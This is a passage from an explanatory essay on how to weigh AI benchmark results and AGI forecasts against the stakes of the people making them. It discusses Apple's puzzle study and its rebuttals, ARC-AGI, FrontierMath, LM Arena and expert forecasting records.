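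Every reasoning model did worse as the puzzles grew, and beyond some size its accuracy fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi this began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also started to write out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. Supplying the solution method in the prompt did not help. In River Crossing the models mostly failed with just three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

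The results are that certain models failed certain puzzles under stated conditions, but the conclusion is a claim about mechanism that extends to future models built in a similar way. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, went further in *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, writing that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote". He also admitted a weakness in the argument, that many people fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks too.

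### The objections to Apple's study

The most widely discussed reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argued that the failures came mainly from the design of the experiment.

One objection was that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, the limit allows a 12-disk solution (roughly 41,000 tokens) but not a 13-disk one (82,000). However, an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and argues that the models were cutting their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

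That explains some failures, but not the ones the Apple team describe in their response to critics. In eight-disk puzzles, the first illegal or wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, so the model had not simply abbreviated a correct answer. The team did drop puzzles with more than 12 disks from their results.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was much stronger. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. The Apple team included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for failing them. They later removed these cases and replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

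Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for this puzzle are probably in the training data, and that they were testing whether a model could carry out the steps itself. The two sides were therefore testing different claims. Lawsen's result refutes "these models cannot solve a large Tower of Hanoi" if the claim allows programs, but it doesn't show whether the models can follow a long procedure without one.

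Small errors might also add up to what looks like a sudden collapse. Lawsen calculates that a model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time has only a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. Accumulated errors explain at most part of the pattern, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If its success rate was 95% and its error rate per move had stayed the same, it would have solved the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time. Its accuracy was close to zero, so it must have made more errors per move on the larger puzzle.

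### What later tests found

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated both disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so the length of the answer could not be the problem. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies working together did worse and began to struggle at four disks.

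The results on River Crossing changed greatly once every puzzle had a solution. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the case the Apple team had cited in their defence. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, which has few valid solutions. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

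Other researchers have confirmed that token limits do not fully explain the Tower of Hanoi result. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that they were not the main constraint. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), researchers numbered the disks at random so that a memorised solution would not work, and gave the models an explicit method. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences.

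Newer models have raised the limit. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 were the only models that did not collapse completely at the fourth level of a Tower of Hanoi test. A system can also get past the limit without a better model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split a 20-disk puzzle into small pieces and made the more than one million moves needed to solve it without a mistake.

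The evidence therefore still supports the narrow claim that several reasoning models from 2025 could not write out the moves for much more than eight disks, even with enough space. The evidence for a fundamental barrier is much weaker, because some later models got further and a different arrangement of language models removed the problem.

### Did motive or inspection expose the flaws?

Apple had an obvious stake. Information Age's *Puzzles break advanced AI models, Apple research finds* points out that the paper appeared just days before the company's own AI announcements, and all the models in the study came from other developers. But a reader who discounted the paper for that reason would have trusted all of it a little less, including the Tower of Hanoi results that others later reproduced, and would not have learned that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Lawsen showed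 they were impossible with a known mathematical result, which would have been just as decisive against a university team with no product to sell.

The reply also involved an interested party, since Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, and Claude's developer, Anthropic, made one of the models that had failed. An earlier version of the reply assumed that models had to write out every intermediate position of the puzzle, which made the solutions look far longer than they were. Lawsen corrected the argument after commenters pointed out that in practice the models go straight to the final list of moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues disclose a grant from Google's charitable arm and say it had no role in the work. The grant is no reason to discount their finding that a Google model failed the Tower of Hanoi, because that finding goes against Google's interest.

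Knowing about a stake can still help a reader decide what to check first. If a company gains when its rivals' models fail, a reader should check early that the tasks were possible and that the models had enough time, space and tools. This doesn't show that Apple's interests caused the mistake, because a careless but neutral researcher could also have made it.

### PlanBench

Some critics of language models have built tests that later showed the models' progress. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has spent decades on automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. He argues that language models should propose plans and separate software should check them. In 2022 his group published "Large language models still can't plan", and the group's benchmark, PlanBench, became a standard test of that claim. PlanBench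 includes puzzles about stacking blocks and delivering packages, some with the familiar words disguised so that a model cannot rely on having seen similar puzzles.

Those early failures are out of date. In 2024 the same group tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and reported a large improvement, which Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge in their paper. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) gives results for four PlanBench tasks, two of them disguised. Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of about 97% of problems without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse unaided, but with a planning framework it solved every problem in three of the tasks and over 90% in the fourth.

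That study tested a framework its own researchers had designed, so they had a stake in showing that unaided models do badly. A reader might reasonably ask whether the researchers got the best out of GPT-5.4. This concern doesn't apply to the Gemini result, because the framework made a difference of only 0.1 percentage points there.

Models can also handle far larger problems than before. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) used block-stacking problems with up to 477 blocks. The models produced valid plans at that size, and plans of up to 1,194 steps, according to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026). A valid plan is not necessarily the shortest, but it is enough to refute the claim that current models "cannot plan". Kambhampati's case for checking plans separately is less affected, because a model that is right 97%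 of the time still cannot guarantee that any particular plan will work.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet created the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. Each problem shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Chollet long argued that scaling language models would not produce this ability to learn, and co-founded Ndea, a laboratory that works on program synthesis. Low scores for language models would therefore support Chollet's theory and benefit the company.

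The scores are no longer low. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, at 98.5% on the first version of the test, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third. The third version, the set of puzzle games on which GPT-6 Astra got two different scores, came out only in March 2026. That spring, ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reported that the best models scored under 1%, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% by late July, and GPT-6 reached 99.95% in early September.

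The scoring makes the low scores in this climb look worse than the performance behind them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a model's score on each level depends on the square of its efficiency compared with people. If a good human player finishes a level in 10 moves and the model takes 100, the model scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%, although it completed the level. A score near zero could therefore mean that the model failed or that it succeeded but used many more moves than a person would.

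Some of the later gain came from elicitation. ARC Prize had measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, and OpenAI objected that the model did far better with two additional settings. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects software built specially for the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use, if the developer reports the settings and the cost. The Decoder took this as a concession that ARC Prize's score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses. Even with the standard one, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, twice the best score from July.

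Computing budgets matter on the older versions too. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on the second version, while a winning entry in a contest that strictly limited computing power scored 24%. The survey also raises the possibility that much of the progress comes from training on huge numbers of similar artificial puzzles. A score alone cannot show whether that is true, but the models' recorded reasoning may offer evidence. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff wrote out a correct strategy for each public game and had AI coding tools compare it with that reasoning to find where the models went wrong.

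ARC Prize has also reported results that went against its expectations. Before launching the third version of its benchmark, its staff predicted that even when models won, they would need many more moves than people. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize published both the result and its failed prediction. It maintains that the result does not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life.

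Chollet's stake in finding something models cannot do affects what ARC Prize tests next much more than it affects the results. That stake may well be why he brings out a harder test whenever models master the last one, but the old tests and their scores stay public, so anyone can see which limits models have overcome.

### Weak comparators in claims of success

Claims of success need the same treatment, starting with the comparator. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as a fluid's speed and pressure change over space and time. Standard numerical methods for solving them can be slow, so many researchers have tried to speed this up with machine learning. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method on fluid equations. Of these, 60 (79%) had used a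 weak baseline, meaning a comparator that was easier to beat than it should have been. The review also found widespread signs of publication bias and of articles leaving out unfavourable results.

Suppose a neural network solves a problem in one second with an error of 1%, and a standard method takes 100 seconds with an error of 0.01%. The network looks 100 times faster, but on a coarser grid the standard method might reach a 1% error in two seconds, so at equal accuracy the network would be only twice as fast. A reader who kept the original comparison and discounted it by a third for the researchers' stake would still believe the network was 67 times faster.

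Some of the methods counted in McGreivy and Hakim's 79% might still have beaten a stronger comparator by a smaller margin, so the figure doesn't show that all of them were useless. But it is high enough that readers in this field should assume the comparator is weak until the article shows otherwise. The people making these claims were mostly researchers promoting their own methods, so allegiance and the ordinary pressure to publish may be enough to cause the problem without company money.

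### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Chatbot Arena, now called LM Arena, ranks models using scores based on visitors' votes. Visitors see answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few developers knew they could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the one that did best. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of its match-ups instead of half.

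The gain from picking the best-scoring version depends on how many versions the developer tries. If the versions' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 27 points, the best of two will beat the average by about 15 points, the best of five by 31 and the best of 20 by 50. Readers who know the number of versions can roughly correct for this. Otherwise, they should disregard a small lead. Some of the difference between versions may be real, in which case the developer has picked one that voters prefer, and the ranking is misleading only if customers get a different version.

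*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Meta submitted an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, that differed substantially from the model it released. Restating claims about the submitted version with its exact model name would have exposed the difference.

### FrontierMath and the two scores for o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. The next-best model had solved 2%, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. On the same day, the mathematicians who had written the problems learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of them had not known, and that Epoch had needed OpenAI's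 permission to disclose the company's involvement. OpenAI owned 300 problems and could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50.

Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the material. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one reader urged Epoch to get this in writing and offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse.

In April 2025, Epoch tested the public release of o3, which solved about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, took the gap as a reason to examine AI benchmarks closely. If both scores measured the same thing, the lead over the next-best model would have shrunk from 23 points to 8, a much larger correction than the one-third discount the drug trials suggested.

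But the scores measured different things. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had described the original result as coming from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and the public model used less computing power. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, and that it tested 180 problems while Epoch tested 290. OpenAI's figure may have been accurate for the system it tested, but it was a poor guide to what a customer would get. A listener who asked which model was tested and how much computing power it used would have known to wait for another test.

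Epoch has tested whether access to the problems helped OpenAI. By the time of GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI could see the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the main set. The model solved 52% of those and 42% of the rest. On the 48 hardest problems, known as Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Neither difference was statistically significant. The first comparison included too few problems to be very reassuring, since the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to 25 percentage points, but the two results together show no sign of cheating.

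### FrontierMath in 2026

Google DeepMind took more care over independence when it tested a mathematics system on Tier 4. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and that the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, which was then a record. This procedure removes most doubts about honesty, but the comparison with other models remains uncertain because they usually have a computing limit and this system had none. The result shows what the system can do, but not that it would beat GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% with the same amount of computing.

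In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states the funding, the tools and a limit of one million tokens per problem. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose, although the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4. The faulty problems had made every model look worse than it was, and discounting claims for a developer's stake would not have corrected that.

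In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, equivalent to 40 of the 41 private problems. Readers might discount this score because OpenAI ran the test itself and could see some of the problems in advance. Anthropic has no such access, and its model had already scored 88% in Epoch's own test. A model can therefore reach most of OpenAI's score without its developer seeing the problems, and only the last ten points or so depend on trusting OpenAI.

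### What is left on trust

Much of OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, needs little or no discount once a reader has checked it. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize measured the same score with a harness it describes publicly. OpenAI says it reports each model's best result at any effort setting, which could hide worse runs, but ARC Prize published results for all six settings, and the lowest score with that harness was 96.7%. The announcement also includes tests that OpenAI's model lost, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, where GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Readers can accept that result without a discount because a company has no motive to invent a defeat.

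The discount applies to OpenAI's internal tests, because nobody outside the company can inspect the tasks or repeat the runs. On one set of database tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.8%. OpenAI chose the tasks, ran both models and decided to publish the result. Taking a third off the 6.1-point lead leaves about four points, while the alternative discounts of one half and one sixth leave about three and five. If OpenAI released the tasks and an outside group ran both models on them, the reader could use the new scores without a discount.

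## How to weigh a forecast about scaling or AGI

A forecast of AGI by 2030 has no result to inspect yet, so listeners can't change the comparator or repeat the test as they could with a benchmark score. By the time the date arrives, investors and governments may already have acted on the forecast. The people with the largest stakes also know more than their listeners, because they have used their companies' unreleased models. The best evidence a listener has is how similar forecasts turned out and who made them.

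### Different events called AGI

Two people who give different dates for AGI may not disagree, because they may mean different things by the term. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and defined this as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is sceptical of the date, and describes the forecast as apparently the only official one about AGI from an AI company.

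The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, set a different standard for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its article *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of each job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote gives a harder standard, which is to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Another survey, which Epoch AI scored, asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, apparently including physical work.

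Someone could, without contradiction, expect AI to meet Anthropic's standard in 2027, LEAP's in 2040 and the last one in 2050. A model might make discoveries in biology but be unable to run a payroll department, or might run one at ten times the cost of the staff. A listener who discounts the earliest date because of the forecaster's stake, without checking the definitions, may be correcting for a disagreement that doesn't exist.

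### Do optimists become AI researchers?

*Group Differences in AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, a research project that studies AI forecasts, compares public statements about when human-level AI would become more likely than not. Among statements made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working on AGI itself, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside the field. Futurists were about as optimistic as the AGI researchers, with a median of 2031.

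AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that part of this gap comes from who enters each field. People who already expect rapid progress are more likely to take up AI, and the most hopeful of them are more likely to work on AGI. Suppose the estimates of equally well-informed people follow a bell curve centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of 20 years, and only those who expect AGI before 2060 join the field. The average estimate in the field would then be 2044, even if nobody's estimate was distorted.

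Selection of this kind biases an average of published forecasts only if some groups' forecasts are published more often than others'. But 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, so the average would include too many optimists. AI Impacts estimates the resulting error at "roughly decades", and no larger than the gaps between the groups' forecasts. It thinks most of the error is in the AI groups' forecasts, because those groups are much smaller than the groups they came from.

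The main reason for doubt, also from AI Impacts, is that AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more about it. Wishful thinking could produce the same gap without any selection. The data are also thin, with 41 statements over at least 12 years and only six from outsiders.

Selection and expertise would each lead insiders to give earlier AGI dates. If expertise explains the gap, insiders' forecasts should be more accurate on average than outsiders', and if selection does, less accurate. It is too early to check the AGI dates, but many shorter-term forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

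### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments on world events. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

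Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
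| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Multiplying the four probabilities in each column gives about 0.0020 for the experts and 0.000031 for the superforecasters. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But one unexpectedly fast improvement in language models could have produced all four. If the correlation between them is 0.5, they count as about 1.6 independent results under the formula for agreeing experts, and the ratio falls to about 5, which still favours the experts but much less strongly.

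On the climate questions, superforecasters and experts instead overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

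In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This fits AI Impacts' suggestion that specialists are optimistic about their own subject. That optimism made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology, so a fixed discount for it would have improved the climate forecasts and worsened the AI ones. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be chance.

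The tournament also gave listeners two reasons not to rely on any single forecaster. Individual participants didn't beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though even the median didn't clearly beat the trend.

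### A survey of people who expected AGI soon

The AI Digest surveyed 421 people for their 2025 forecasts, most of whom had found the survey through the organisation's newsletter or posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. If these beliefs had inflated their forecasts for 2025, those forecasts should have been too high.

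In a survey whose results Epoch AI published with the AI Digest and another forecasting group, forecasters mostly did not overestimate AI progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were too high on a set of software repairs (88% against 80.9%) and too low on simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%) and hacking competitions (62% against 82%). They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the three reached $30.4 billion. The forecasters worked from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch calculates that a forecast of tripled revenue from the correct figure would still have reached only $19.2 billion.

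They did overestimate how much the public would worry. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. People who think AI is the most important issue of their time may find it easy to believe that others will soon agree.

The error on hacking shows that discounting for someone's interests can make a forecast worse. Many respondents recognized that companies had a real stake in the results of a hacking test, and guessed that they would avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny. Judging from the few dozen explanations people gave, Epoch thinks this was one of two main reasons the forecasts were too low.

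People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. One reason is that a person can expect AGI to arrive late without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly. Epoch gives the example of Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away, largely because he doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards it. Since he doubts the benchmarks themselves, even very high scores would not show that he was wrong about this.

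### Eighteen months of underestimates

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated progress, and only slightly.

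Some of the misses were very large. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was among the few who had predicted this kind of progress. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

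Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, made similar mistakes. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd blames two errors, neither of which involves a stake. Progress had sped up in 2024, and it was unclear whether that would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also failed to appreciate that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a model gain two points in a year and expects two more the next year will then underestimate it.

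Todd's forecast about scaling has held up so far. In March 2025, Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training on more text, reinforcement learning, giving models more computing power when they answer, and building software that lets them act as agents. A forecast like this is easier to judge than a date for AGI because anyone can check each part every year.

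Todd has a stake in finding that the companies were nearly right. Todd's March 2025 article also argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and readers accused Todd of falling for company hype, so the finding defends that earlier judgement. But the benchmark scores are public, and Todd reports forecasting misses in detail, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion that may prove too high.

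### Predictions by company leaders

Company leaders have also made forecasts that failed. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass "any single human by the end of 2025", according to *Introducing LEAP*. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, marks this prediction as missed, along with Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Of the five forecasts the website had settled by September 2026, only the one that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true.

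This looks much worse than Todd's verdict, partly because the two measure different things. Under hit-or-miss grading, a prediction that comes true three months late counts the same as one that never comes true. Todd considers how late the leaders were, and suggests that listeners would have done well to expect whatever leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

The scenario *AI 2027* gives a more precise estimate of lateness for a different group, independent researchers. It described month by month how AI might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), put progress on the scenario's numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, later raised to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts the pace at 70–90% of that predicted. At 75%, something due in 12 months takes 16.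 But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion, according to Todd.

We also can't estimate c, the chance that someone makes a claim regardless of the evidence, from the ledger's four misses. That requires knowing how often leaders predict something when it is not going to happen. The ledger shows how often prominent predictions failed, but it leaves out every occasion when a leader could have made a bold forecast and didn't. It also includes only "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be the boldest.

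Outsiders can overshoot too. *2025 in AI predictions* records an X user's forecast that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 37.2% by then.

Leaders' forecasts about jobs deserve more caution than their forecasts about technology. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period has not ended, but Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they have been right. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same split in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older scenario whose technical predictions held up while most of its political and cultural ones failed. An executive who has seen the next model knows something about its abilities but little about how quickly hospitals and law firms will change how they work.

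### The expert panel

LEAP began in June 2025 and surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. When asked about AGI in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, while superforecasters expect it in 2047.

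The 2050 date is easy to misread because it is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

The organisers also asked about METR's time horizon, which measures the longest software task, in hours of human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In October Todd judged that a forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track.

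*Introducing LEAP* reports that industry staff on the panel did not expect faster progress than the others, as they should have if working for the AI industry distorted people's forecasts. In the first three waves, the organisers compared every pair of expert groups on each relevant question, and 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This is good evidence against a large gap between industry and the other groups. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so it is weak evidence about the people with the most valuable shares.

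### Disputes over the panel's questions

The LEAP organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would later say that each description best matched reality. They first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The institute agreed to change the wording.

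Critics also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious, because it assumed AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Panellists who expected less had no slower option. The organisers replied that these panellists could still choose the slow scenario as the closest match, but the label "slow" may have led some to treat that much progress as the minimum.

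In early 2026 the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat human superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench by 2028, earlier than experts (2030) or the public (2033). The institute described the superforecasters as "the most bullish group". The forecasting company Good Judgment replied in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many of them thought the test favoured AI. The test compared new AI systems with a human score from 2024, included many questions about weather and sports, and gave developers repeated attempts. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it gains if clients think an AI win on this test would mean little.

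Its points about the test are sound, whoever made them. Superforecasters also had a stake in predicting that AI would take a long time to match them, so the early date they gave went against their own interest, but it was still too late. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters had equalled or beaten the best human forecasters on ForecastBench and similar tests by November 2026, although it was unclear how well they could answer less conventional questions.

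### What insiders know

Private information is the best reason to listen to people with a stake. A developer's staff may use a model for months before the public sees it, and executives see sales figures before anyone reports them. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* acknowledges that laboratories may have passed some of its milestones without disclosing them, which would make its count of milestones met too low.

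Better information can outweigh a considerable bias. Suppose an outside expert with no stake predicts that a capability will arrive within a year. They make such predictions in 60% of cases where the capability does arrive and 40% of cases where it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. An insider who has seen early results would, if they followed the evidence, make the prediction in 95% of cases where it is true and 10% where it is false. If the insider's stake creates a 0.5 chance (c) that they would make the prediction whatever the evidence, their ratio is (0.5 + 0.475) ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. The insider's prediction is still stronger evidence than the outsider's, and would remain so until c passed about 0.62. At a c of 0.9, the insider's ratio would be only 1.09.

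An insider's information advantage should shrink as the forecast extends further ahead. Someone who has seen a model due for release in March knows a lot about AI capabilities that month, something about the following year and very little about 2040. For long forecasts, insiders' information is not much better than anyone else's, but they still have a financial stake, because a company's share price today depends partly on what investors expect in ten years.

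Insiders' access can also give their general opinions more authority than they deserve. A listener can ask what the insider has seen that bears on the claim, and whether outsiders will soon be able to check it. The claim "Our next model completes day-long programming tasks, and customers will have it in two months" draws on private information and can soon be tested, unlike "We now know how to build AGI."

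### What the recent record can't settle

Someone who ignored company leaders since early 2025 and relied on superforecasters would have been less accurate about AI's technical progress. So would someone who pushed every researcher's date back by decades, as AI Impacts' estimate seemed to imply they should. This is evidence against discounting these forecasts entirely, but it comes from a short period in which nearly all the surprises had the same cause.

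Someone who always predicts rapid progress will seem well informed whenever progress is rapid. Company leaders may have been nearly right because they had seen the next models, or because their stake made them optimistic when optimism happened to be correct. We can distinguish these explanations by checking whether they can also predict what will go slowly. Their early forecasts about agents joining the workforce suggest they are not especially good at this.

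Errors in earlier periods may have gone the other way. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. If they had, anyone who applied the lesson of 2026 to those forecasts would have adjusted them in the wrong direction.

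Success with short forecasts may not carry over to AGI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their views about risks by 2100. The long-term views of the most accurate quarter of forecasters are therefore no special guide. Benchmarks and revenue also cover only part of what people mean by AGI. A company's models could double its sales and score 100% on every current test but still fail at some ordinary office jobs.

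### Combining the groups

A listener can still use every group by asking about its record, its access and its stake.

| Source | Recent record on AI | Access to unreleased models | What the stake favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Slightly too fast overall, with some bad misses | Full | Early dates |
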